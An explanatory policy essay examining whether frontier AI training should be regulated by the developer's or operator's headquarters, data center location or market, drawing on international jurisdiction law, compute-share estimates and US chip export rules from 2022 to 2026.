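# Company Headquarters or Data Center Location: Which Should Decide Who Regulates Frontier AI Training

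## The companies, places and legal powers involved in one training run

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable AI systems of their time, by using chips to run an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data. The calculations adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output becomes useful. A large run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The chips are in data centers, which can be far from the company that wants the model. Several governments have written or proposed rules for such training. Some worry about misuse of the models or loss of control over them, while others want to keep computing power from a rival. All of them have to decide whom their rules cover.

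An anchor is the fact that brings a company or an activity under a country's rules. A headquarters rule applies because the company, or the parent that ultimately controls it, is based in the country. A location rule applies because the computers are physically there. A market rule applies because somebody offers or uses the model there, wherever its maker trained it. All three anchors lead to the same government if a company trains in its own building in its own country and sells only there, but many AI companies do not work like that.

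### An invented run and the companies behind it

In a hypothetical training run, the developer, meaning the company that designs and trains the model, has its offices in San Francisco and is incorporated in Delaware, as US technology companies often are. It needs 100,000 top-grade chips for a month and owns none, so it rents them from a cloud company headquartered in Texas. The cloud company has spare chips in Johor, in southern Malaysia, where it operates through a Malaysian subsidiary set up to hold the equipment. A separate Malaysian property firm owns the building and supplies the electricity, cooling and security guards.

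The developer's engineers start the run from San Francisco and never travel to Johor. They have remote access, which means they use computing power over a network without owning or receiving the hardware. The run takes a month and produces a set of files, which the engineers copy to servers in other countries. The developer then begins to sell subscriptions in France.

Three units describe the size of all this. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication on numbers with a fractional part, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP that went into it. Laws that single out frontier training usually do so by this total. TPP, total processing performance, is the unit in which US export rules measure chips: the trillions of operations that a chip can perform in a second at its peak, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's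 H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. (On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many, and the product stays the same.)

The H100 has also become a unit of computing power. *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks computing power, divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The 100,000 H100-equivalents in Johor have a combined TPP of about 1.58 billion. If they sustain 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, they perform 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. FLOP measure the amount of computation done, while TPP and H100-equivalents measure speed. A legal threshold in FLOP therefore applies to a training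 run, and a threshold in TPP applies to a chip or a building full of them.

Renting hardware, as in this example, is common. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic "own very little of the hardware they use" and rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million. The error ranges are wide (842,000 to 1.7 million for Anthropic) because Epoch AI has to infer use from power figures, financial filings and analysts' estimates.

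The developer is often a different company from the operator, which runs the data center or rents out its computing power, but one company can be both. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab, for example, belong to parents that own very large numbers of chips. SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, trains its own models and also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google, so it is both a developer and an operator for its competitors. Real chains of companies can also be longer than the one in the invented example. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft gets some of its computing power from smaller specialized clouds and rents it to its own customers, and that outside investors or the data center's builder may own part of the hardware through a joint venture.

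*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which built a dataset of 775 data center projects outside the United States, counts a company as an operator if it either runs the facility or provides cloud services from it. In Johor, that definition might fit both the cloud company and the property firm. From here on, "operator" means the cloud company and its subsidiary, and "building owner" means the property firm.

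Because the developer and the operator have headquarters in different places, a proposal to regulate by headquarters has to specify which company's it means. The developer's headquarters is in San Francisco and the operator's is in Texas. The choice matters little to the US federal government, which has authority over both companies, but it matters to the two states. If the developer were in Shanghai and nothing else changed, a rule based on the developer's headquarters would give China authority over the run, while one based on the operator's would leave it with the United States.

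### Four tasks of oversight

A government that wants to oversee the run in Johor has four things to do, and they are the yardstick for every anchor.

A regulator has to learn that the run is planned. The developer's staff know this months ahead. The data center operator knows that someone has booked 100,000 chips for a month but may not know why, and the building owner may know only that its tenant expects to use a lot of power.

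The regulator then has to check that the run is what the developer declared, by reading records, questioning engineers or sending people into the building. This is complicated by the fact that companies rarely use all their computing power for one purpose. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and training and inference, which is the running of finished models for users. In 2024, most of the research and training share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Finding 100,000 chips in use therefore doesn't prove that a training run is under way.

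To stop the run, a government has to get someone to end the job, close the customer's account or cut the power before the month ends. It can punish a violation only if there is a person or asset it can act against, such as a director, a bank account, a rack of chips or a license to sell.

Operators could help with much of this. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Lennart Heim and others, say operators could keep records, verify what AI companies promise about their use of computing power, and act as enforcers. They call an operator's nationality a jurisdictional "hook", a legal basis for a government to claim authority over something otherwise beyond its reach. They estimate that US companies run 48 percent, by investment value, of the projects they found abroad, so the hook is worth taking seriously. They add that claiming jurisdiction does not guarantee control, which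 also depends on the government's power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between the countries involved.

### Making rules and enforcing them

International lawyers divide a state's authority into parts, and this division explains much about the Johor case. A standard account is the *Restatement (Fourth) of the Foreign Relations Law of the United States* (2018), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners. It is not binding, but courts and scholars rely on it. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) sets out its three categories. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to "make law applicable to persons, property, or conduct". Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply that law through courts or tribunals, and jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to use state power to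 compel obedience. Each has its own limits, and those on enforcement are by far the strictest.

The classic authority is a case about a shipping accident. On August 2, 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish coal ship *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore to give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of 22 pounds. France protested that only French courts could try a French officer for what he had done aboard a French ship, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice in The Hague.

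The court found for Turkey in 1927, on the president's casting vote. Under its judgment, reproduced in H2O, an open library of law casebooks, a state may not "exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State" unless some rule or agreement permits it. But the court left states wide discretion to apply their laws, at home, to things that happened abroad. Turkey was within its rights because its police had made the arrest in Constantinople. If they had boarded the *Lotus* in a French port without French consent, they would have violated the rule against exercising power in another state's territory, regardless of Turkey's criminal code.

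The US Congress may therefore pass a law about training runs in Malaysia, but US officials may not enter the Johor data center to check compliance without Malaysia's permission. Malaysian police likewise cannot search an office in San Francisco.

A court with power over a company or person can order them to do something with property elsewhere. In *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009), New York's highest court held that a New York court with jurisdiction over a defendant may order the defendant to hand over property outside the state. The appeal papers in the Second Circuit's *Petersen Energia Inversora, S.A.U. v. Argentine Republic* (2025) describe a later example. Judge Loretta Preska, sitting in New York, ordered Argentina to move shares in its oil company from the country's own securities depository to an account in New York. Argentina appealed, and a sovereign state is a special kind of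 defendant, so that order is weak evidence by itself.

If the same logic applied to computing power, a US authority could order the Texas company to shut off servers in Johor. The company's own staff would carry out the order, so no American official would need to enter Malaysia. The authority could enforce the order because the company has offices, money and managers in Texas. This works only as long as the company would rather obey than face the penalty, and Malaysia can make that choice harder by forbidding the company to comply.

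### Grounds for a claim

International law limits whom a state may make laws for, even if it never enforces them. According to the Restatement, customary international law requires a "genuine connection" between the state and whatever it regulates, which is a stricter starting point than the freedom the *Lotus* court allowed. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) lists the connections that the Restatement recognizes, and three of them are the most relevant to AI training.

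Territory is the simplest basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate the persons, property and conduct within its borders. Malaysia can therefore regulate the data center building, its chips and everyone who works there, and France can regulate the sale of subscriptions in France.

The nationality principle lets a state regulate "the conduct, interests, status, and relations of its nationals outside its territory". Companies, like people, have nationalities, so the United States can regulate what both the developer and the Texas operator do in Johor. Brown (2024) writes in *Extraterritorial State Criminal Law, Post-Dobbs* that US states can also apply their laws to people beyond their borders, and can in some circumstances prosecute their own citizens for what they did elsewhere. California therefore has an argument for regulating a San Francisco company's conduct in Malaysia, and a weaker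 one for regulating the Texas operator.

The effects principle is the most flexible of the three. A state may regulate conduct abroad "that has a substantial effect within its territory". France would need this principle to regulate the training itself and not only the sale, for example by requiring certain tests during the month in Johor on the ground that an untested model could harm people in France.

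The other grounds on the list are harm to a state's nationals abroad, threats to its security, and crimes of universal concern such as piracy. These could matter in an emergency, but they are an odd basis for routine supervision.

It is unsettled how much connection a country needs to an activity before it can regulate it. Ryngaert complains that the Restatement does not define this, and that some territorial links are too weak to count. One doubtful link is a payment between two foreigners that touches the United States only because a US bank clears the dollars. AI training raises similar unsettled questions, such as whether a single French subscriber would be enough, or a copy of the weights stored for an hour on a server in Ireland.

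There is also no settled way to choose between two states that both have good claims. The previous Restatement (1987) treated it as a rule of international law that a state must not regulate where doing so would be unreasonable given other states' interests. The 2018 version treats this only as a principle that US courts may use when interpreting US statutes. Ryngaert would like reasonableness to count for more, but concedes that state practice does not support the older view. In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), the US Supreme Court applied American antitrust law to London reinsurers that Britain already regulated, and found no conflict between the two sets of laws. In *Wood Pulp* (1988), the European Court of Justice declined to weigh other countries' interests before applying European competition rules. The developer in the example may therefore have to satisfy the United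 States, Malaysia and France at the same time.

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress has clearly indicated otherwise. If Congress wants a headquarters rule to cover a company's training runs in Johor, it should say so in the statute.

Criddle argues that laws governing foreigners abroad subject a people to rules it never agreed to, and so violate its right to self-determination, even where the usual principles of jurisdiction would allow them. Criddle's examples include European rules on how Silicon Valley companies deploy AI. The objection is weaker where a state regulates its own nationals abroad and lets them take part in its politics, and it does not apply where the law puts into effect a norm that the other people has accepted, for instance by treaty. Criddle is proposing how lawyers ought to think, and grants that few international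 lawyers now dispute the broad reach of national laws. Still, the objection does not apply equally to regulation by headquarters and by data center location, since nobody in Johor is living under foreign law if Malaysia writes the rules for a data center there.

### Which country a company belongs to

The nationality principle is easy to apply only when a company's nationality is clear. Most people have a nationality from birth, but a company's depends on how its lawyers structured it, and there are at least four ways to interpret that structure.

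The oldest test is the place of incorporation, the country under whose law the founders created the company. The leading case involved Barcelona Traction, Light and Power, which was incorporated in Canada but supplied electricity in Spain, much as a company incorporated in Delaware might use chips in Johor. Belgium said many of the shareholders were Belgian, and it eventually sued Spain for their losses after a Spanish court declared the company bankrupt in 1948. The International Court of Justice (1970) held that, by the traditional rule, the right to protect a company belongs to the state under whose laws it is incorporated and where it has its registered office, which in this case was Canada. Belgium lost by 15 votes to 1, according to *Barcelona Traction*, a commentary from Cambridge University Press.

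Two details of the judgment bear on AI companies. The judges called the incorporation in Canada "an act of free choice", and did not object that the company had always done business elsewhere, since that was its declared purpose. But they also relied on fifty years of accounts, share registers and board meetings in Canada, so they did not have to decide how much weight incorporation would carry if the company had only a mailbox there. The case is a limited precedent here because it settled which government may complain on a company's behalf, and who may regulate the company may have a different answer.

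US courts start from the same point with foreign companies. A Supreme Court opinion about a British Virgin Islands company, available on FindLaw, repeats an old rule that treats a corporation of a foreign state as a citizen of that state.

The real seat test assigns a company to the state where its central management is located, wherever the company is registered. The International Court of Justice noted that some states protect a company incorporated under their law only if its seat, management or center of control is also on their territory, or if their nationals own a substantial part of the shares. It found that "no absolute test" of this kind had won general acceptance.

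US law uses a corporation's principal place of business, along with its state of incorporation, to decide which states it belongs to. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), the US Supreme Court defined the principal place of business as the "nerve center", the place from which senior officers direct the company, normally its headquarters. The developer in the example is therefore at home in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and in California, where it has its principal place of business.

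The last test gives every subsidiary the nationality of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. This departs from the usual rule that each company is treated as a separate legal person. However, the International Court of Justice accepted that courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", partly to prevent "the evasion of legal requirements or of obligations". It also noted that governments in both world wars looked past companies' separate legal status to identify enemy owners. US export rules on AI chips now use an ultimate-parent test for much the same purpose.

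The subsidiary in Johor shows how much the four tests can differ. It is Malaysian by incorporation and American by ultimate parent. Its real seat and principal place of business depend on whether the managers in Johor make decisions or carry out those made in Texas. An outsider would find this hard to establish, and a company could change it quickly.

### Who could order whom

The table covers the governments one by one, and each row assumes that the government's legislature has passed a matching law.

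| Government | Companies it can order directly | Ground | Orders it could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Developer, operator | Nationality, and territory for their US offices | Report the planned run; open records held at home; end the job or the customer's access; pay a fine |
| California | Developer | Territory, and its tie to a company based there | Report the planned run; publish safety plans; pay a fine |
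| Texas | Operator | Territory, and its tie to a company based there | Keep records of large customers; pay a fine |
| Malaysia | Building owner, operator's subsidiary | Territory | Admit inspectors; hand over local records; cut the power; surrender the chips |
| France, with the European Union | Whoever offers the model in France | Territory for the sale, effects for the training | Supply documents about the training; withdraw the model; pay a fine |

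Suppose on the tenth day of the run somebody at the developer warns a US regulator that the model is behaving dangerously. The regulator orders the developer to stop, and an engineer in San Francisco can end the job within minutes. If the developer refuses, the regulator turns to the operator's headquarters, where staff may be able to close the account over the network. If someone has to act on site in Johor, headquarters must instruct the subsidiary, a Malaysian company whose employees must obey Malaysian law. If the Malaysian government wants the run to continue, those employees face conflicting demands from headquarters and the government.

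If the warning reaches a Malaysian official instead, that official can go to the building with the police, and the owner can switch off the electricity without any foreign company's agreement. But the official may not find an explanation of the training run there, because the contract, the customer's name and the plans for the model may all be in Texas or San Francisco. A Malaysian order can obtain them only to the extent that the subsidiary holds copies or the parent chooses to help.

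If the developer does not yet do business in France, the French authorities have nobody to contact on the tenth day. If it already sells an older model there, they can demand information about the new one and threaten the existing sales. Once the new model is on the market, they can ask how the developer trained it and fine it for a false answer, but by then another customer is using the chips in Johor.

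## Measurements of how much computing power each anchor reaches

When an American company runs chips in Malaysia, both governments have a claim to regulate them. How common this is determines how much a headquarters rule would add to a location rule. No public register lists the world's data centers or the chips inside them, so researchers have built estimates from press reports, cloud companies' websites and financial filings. Most of the estimates concern the United States, because the largest cloud companies are American. None measures how much computing power a market rule would reach, because that would require knowing where each model later went on sale.

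### Operators of data centers outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries and found data center projects in 123 of them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects". They went through the news articles, government announcements and industry reports themselves, and recorded 26 facts about each project. By the time they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had recorded 775 projects, which represented about $360 billion of existing and planned investment.

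| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country, if not China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran fewer than a fifth of the projects, but those projects were large. US companies also had little direct competition from Chinese companies. In 26 countries the only operators with any investment were American, and in eight they were Chinese. Only five countries (Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia) had both.

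To turn this into a share of the world's computing power, Richardson and colleagues needed to know how much of it is in the United States. They took a figure of 54 percent from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. That leaves 46 percent abroad, and they assumed that US companies run 48 percent of it, the same share as in their dataset:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

By this estimate, a US rule based on data center location would cover 54 percent of the world's computing power, and one that also applied to US operators abroad would cover 76 percent. Using the 56 percent figure for AI projects instead of 48 percent raises the second figure to 80 percent.

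### How well the 76 percent holds up

The calculation treats every project without a known operator as if no American company ran it. Those projects hold 36 percent of the value. US companies account for three-quarters of the rest (48 of 64 percentage points). If they ran the same share of the projects with unknown operators, total US reach would be a little over 88 percent. If they ran all of them, it would be about 93 percent.

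Planned projects often have no announced operator, and some may turn out to have an American one. But the researchers began with a list of 26 well-known companies, all but four of them American or Chinese, and counted these as operators unless a check showed otherwise. They were therefore more likely to leave a project unidentified if a small local firm ran it than if Microsoft did, so 88 percent looks more like a high estimate than a central one.

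Investment is also a loose proxy for computing power. Companies that buy chips in bulk pay less for each, and construction wages and shipping costs differ between countries, as Richardson and colleagues acknowledge. One announced sum may include the chips while another covers only the land, the building and the power connection. Many projects had no published value, so the 48 percent figure excludes them.

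A larger problem is that the two figures in the calculation cover different sets of facilities. Synergy's 54 percent refers to hyperscale data centers, the very large facilities of the biggest cloud and internet companies. The 775 projects include government clouds, scientific supercomputers and plans that may come to nothing. Of these projects, 12 percent had reported delays, cancellations or similar trouble, as had 30 percent of those in Malaysia. Asking a search engine about "sovereign" projects probably also favors the kind that governments like to announce. Hyperscale capacity abroad may therefore have a different mix of operators from this sample.

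China is where the mismatch matters most. Chinese companies operate only 5 percent of the value in the dataset, which Richardson and colleagues themselves consider an underestimate. Later figures suggest that it is a severe one. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, describe a building-by-building count by SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip and data center industries. It puts US data centers at 56 gigawatts of power capacity by the end of 2026 and China's at a little over 24. The rest of Asia and the Pacific has about 15, Europe, the Middle East and Africa together about 14, and Latin America about 2. China thus has more than two-fifths of all capacity outside the United States. (Even this is hard to measure. Published estimates for China differ by a factor of 15.)

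The gigawatt figures cover all data centers, including those that store email and process card payments. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers only AI machines, and found that 75 percent of the total computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15 percent was in China.

The share of capacity run by US companies can be recalculated with either set of figures, assuming that they run nothing in China and either half or three-quarters of the capacity in other foreign countries. In the gigawatt figures, half of the 31 gigawatts outside the US and China is 15.5. Adding the 56 gigawatts in the US gives 71.5 out of 111, or 64 percent. The table compares the results, rounded down.

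| Location data | On US soil | Total if US companies run about half of the rest | Total if they run three-quarters of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale capacity, as used by Richardson and colleagues (China not separated) | 54% | 76% | 88% |
| Power capacity of all data centers, from Everlyn and colleagues (China set aside) | 50% | 64% | 71% |
| Performance of AI supercomputers, from Pilz and colleagues (China set aside) | 75% | 80% | 82% |

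The bottom row is the closest to frontier training, and including operators' machines abroad adds the least there, between 5 and 8 points. A location rule would have covered most of what a headquarters rule could because so many of the AI supercomputers in that dataset were already in the United States. The dataset dates from April 2025 and includes only the machines its compilers could find. Extensive construction abroad since then could have raised the figure.

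By contrast, in the countries that host the other data centers, foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the 775 projects by investment value, and Richardson and colleagues could confirm a domestic operator for only 11 percent. So for more than half of the projects, by value, the company running the data center also answers to a government other than the host country's.

### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

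Anyone who rents computing power from a large cloud company has to choose a region, and the companies list their regions publicly. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) used these lists in *Compute North vs. Compute South* to draw the first global map of public cloud computing for AI, meaning computing that any paying customer can rent. In October 2023 they recorded every cloud region of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, and which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent there. They found 187 regions in 39 countries (counting Hong Kong separately), of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips.

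China had 27 of those 101 regions, more than the 22 in the United States, but the chips in them were older. The H100, then Nvidia's newest chip, was available in eight regions in the United States and one in the Netherlands. The A100, released in 2020, was available in 18 American regions, nine Chinese ones and 21 others in 15 countries. The remaining regions offered only the V100, released in 2017.

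Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the countries with chips suited to training the "Compute North". The "Compute South" has older chips, more useful for running finished models, and the "Compute Desert" has no public cloud chips for AI at all. They argue that governments with neither the developers nor a big market might still gain influence through the data centers on their territory, but their map shows that few could have done so in 2023. Brazil and South Africa, for example, each had one region with V100s, so a location rule there would have covered no frontier training in the public cloud.

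The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few dozen H100s counts the same as one with tens of thousands. To fill the gap, the researchers interviewed ten specialists, three of them from large cloud companies. None was willing or able to give numbers, which the companies treat as highly confidential, but they generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type. The census also leaves out private clusters, such as those Meta used to train its early Llama models, and Google's own TPU chips.

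*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), a follow-up by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wú, separates three levels at which a country may control AI computing power: the territory where the machines are, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the company that supplies the chips. In the invented Johor run, the territory is Malaysian, and the cloud provider and the chip supplier, Nvidia, are both American. The third level can give a government influence over machines that are outside its territory and run by a foreign company. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify, including projects with no visible tie to a US company.

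### Owners and users of the chips

Chips are easier to count when companies buy them than to find afterwards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI computing power. Google has the most, equivalent to about 5 million H100s, or a quarter of the world total. Almost 4 million of that (error range 3.1 to 4.5 million) comes from TPUs, which are missing from the Oxford census.

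This concentration makes a headquarters rule easier to apply. A US regulator could reach the owners of most of the world's AI chips by writing to five companies, and it could also write to the developers. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, and so are the main cloud companies they rent from, so the US government would be in charge whether the rule was based on the developer's headquarters or the cloud company's.

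The ownership data doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch AI treats location as outside its scope and notes that the big US cloud companies often build abroad. The data is based mainly on the revenue that chip makers report, and they record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a firm that assembles servers, so the chips may still travel far before they are installed. Epoch AI also maps large AI data centers in its *Frontier AI Data Centers* hub, but in early 2026 the hub covered only a minority of the world's AI computing power.

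The missing number is the share of computing power that is both on US soil and owned by US companies. The share that at least one of the two anchors would give to the United States equals the share on US soil plus the share US companies own, minus this overlap. Suppose 75 percent is on US soil and US companies own 80 percent. The combined reach could be as low as 80 percent, if US companies own everything on US soil, or as high as 100 percent, if all foreign-owned computing power is on US soil. Richardson and colleagues avoid the problem by counting operators only outside the United States, but this requires joining two datasets.

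Smuggled chips are missing from the ownership data. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally through 2025, with a median of 660,000. A rule based on the owner's nationality is little help to a foreign regulator that cannot identify the owner.

### Computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad

The anchors diverge most when a Chinese company trains a model on rented chips in a third country. The developer is headquartered in China, the operator is often headquartered in the United States, and the data center may be in Malaysia. Until November 2026, US rules restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but left those companies largely free to rent the same chips over a network. Several researchers have tried to find out how much computing power they rented.

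*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the amount at about 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper bound starts from the roughly 20 million that chip makers sold from 2022 through 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million, and removing what the leading US developers use leaves 11 million. Adjusting for buyers that Epoch AI does not name leaves about 9 million that customers could rent. The lower bound adds up the rentals that journalists have reported.

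The upper end of this range, nine million, is the total that was available for anyone to rent, and King does not believe that Chinese companies rented nearly that much. If the press reports are accurate, they probably rented around 670,000. But the amount that could be rented is about thirteen times the amount known to be rented, and that is a large gap to settle by relying on press reports. King adds that if cloud companies track the figure, they apparently do not share it with the public or the US government.

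Aqib Zakaria's estimate falls near the bottom of King's range. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, gives a median of 1,026,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Zakaria used a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, adds up the results and repeats this many thousands of times. The inputs were known clusters in Southeast Asia and similar facilities in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The largest source of uncertainty in Southeast Asia was a cluster in Johor that Oracle provides for ByteDance. Zakaria then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. Some deals must have escaped notice, so a multiplier is necessary, but its size is a guess, and the width of the final range depends on how much Zakaria allowed it to vary.

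Rented capacity was the largest item in Zakaria's estimate of all the computing power available to Chinese companies. Domestic chips came to about 904,000 H100-equivalents, legal imports to 460,000 and smuggled chips to 452,000. With rented capacity included, the total was about 2.8 million. Nick Corvino checked this in *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, also for ChinaTalk, by estimating how much computing power China's AI services and training runs need. Corvino also arrived at 2.8 million, and did not see Zakaria's number until both had finished.

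The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Corvino's total depends heavily on one assumption. Corvino calculated that running finished models keeps 237,000 H100-equivalents busy around the clock. If such chips are busy 55 percent of the time, China needs about 431,000 of them, plus another 128,000 for training, or about 558,000 in all. Corvino then assumed that only 20 percent of all China's chips are at work at any moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve or idle between runs, which raises the total to about 2.8 million. At 10 percent the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30 percent 1.9 million. This last step also counts some idle time twice, because the training figure already allowed for idle months. Even a reliable total would not show how much of the computing power was rented.

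The Institute for Progress, a research group in Washington, gives a similar figure for rented capacity. It puts Chinese remote access at 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on coverage in the *South China Morning Post*. Its total for China in 2026 is 4.6 million, nearly 2 million more than ChinaTalk's. Everlyn and colleagues forecast that the data center space large Chinese companies lease abroad will double between 2026 and 2029, to nearly 4 gigawatts, not counting the hundreds of thousands of chips they rent from Western clouds.

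Whether rented chips are useful for training matters for oversight. Zakaria thought long-distance delays would probably keep Chinese companies from using them for large runs. A reader objected in the comments that distance should not be a barrier. This looks right, because the time-sensitive traffic during training passes between chips inside the data center. The engineers only send instructions and collect files, as the developer in San Francisco does with its run in Johor. The reader thought Chinese limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

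### What governments know, and what they could do

The US government does not seem to have had a better number. In August 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that a US agency was still mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had drawn attention to the practice.

Washington could have reduced this ignorance by requiring American cloud companies to report their Chinese customers, since it has authority over their headquarters. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but had not put it into effect when Zakaria wrote. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power served companies based in China, and none would say. Zakaria considers the smaller specialized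 clouds the least understood part of the market. Some of these have their headquarters outside the United States, so a US headquarters rule would miss them, and whether a location rule reached them would depend on the government where they keep their machines.

High coverage can also leave room for a run that nobody supervises. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents and US rules reach 76 percent of them, the remaining 4.8 million are enough for 48 simultaneous runs the size of the one in Johor. In practice, a frontier run needs many good, closely connected chips, and much of the remaining computing power is scattered, outdated or busy with other work. None of these studies provides the share of large, modern clusters that each anchor covers, which would be the useful figure.

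The percentages also don't reflect how hard a claim is to enforce. Richardson and colleagues expect the United States would probably have to negotiate with host countries before using its authority over operators there. But their 76 percent figure counts a chip in Virginia, which American officials can inspect with a court order, the same as one in Johor, where they would need Malaysia's permission.

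## US chip export rules from 2022 to 2026

Between October 2022 and November 2026, the United States changed the anchor of its AI chip rules several times. It started with the country a chip was going to, added the headquarters of the company buying it, wrote and then abandoned a system of worldwide caps, and ended with the headquarters of whoever rents it. This sequence is the closest thing to an experiment on anchors, because one government made all the changes and Chinese companies had strong reasons to look for a way around each version. But the government also changed which chips the rules covered, and demand for AI chips soared throughout, so it is hard to attribute any shift in behavior to the anchor alone.

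These rules are export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, decides which sensitive goods need a license before anyone sends them abroad. Its authority still covers American chips after they leave the country, including when one foreign company sells them to another (a reexport) and when they change hands or uses inside one foreign country (an in-country transfer). The foreign direct product rule extends that authority to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. The US government uses this rule to claim authority over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan and installed in Malaysia.

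The chip's American origin is therefore also a basis for US jurisdiction, and every other basis in this sequence of rules depends on it. The location and headquarters tests only determine when a chip already covered by US rules needs a license.

### From the buyer's location to the buyer's headquarters

The first rule, issued on October 7, 2022, required a license to export advanced AI chips to China. The requirement depended on where the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company needed a license for chips in Beijing, which it was unlikely to get, but it could buy the same chips for a subsidiary in Johor, Malaysia, without one.

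A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) amended the rule so that section 744.23 required a license for chips going to any entity headquartered in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or "whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in" one of those places. (D:5 is the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China.) The example in the rule was a Chinese cloud provider operating in another country. This headquarters test took effect on November 17, 2023, and closed the Johor route for Chinese buyers. The same package extended the destination rule from China to several dozen other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because chips might pass through them on the way to China. The extension did not cover Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil.

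The headquarters test applied to the company that received the chips, not to whoever used them afterwards. A Malaysian firm, or the Texas operator in the hypothetical training run, could still buy 100,000 H100s for a data center in Johor without a license and rent them all to a developer in Shanghai.

### Why renting was lawful

Commerce created this gap long before anyone trained a frontier model. In January 2009 the bureau issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or a cloud is not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The bureau reasoned that a company exports when it ships hardware, sends software or lets people abroad download it, and that someone who runs a program on another company's server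 receives neither hardware nor software. It took the same view of software on American servers that foreigners could use but not download.

This was probably a sensible line for most cloud customers in 2009, but it fits a training run badly. The customer gets the model weights, which are the reason for using the chips, without ever receiving a chip.

The one limit on renting computing power came in May 2025, when the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that suppliers might need a license if they knew that a model trained for a Chinese customer would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

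Members of Congress tried to close the gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control access to a restricted item over a network much as it controls shipment of the item. The House of Representatives passed one version in September 2024, but it lapsed because the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, and sent it to the Senate. The rule that Commerce issued ten months later does not depend on the bill, because it regulates the supply of chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies and does not define the customer's access as an export.

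### Caps by country and privileges by headquarters

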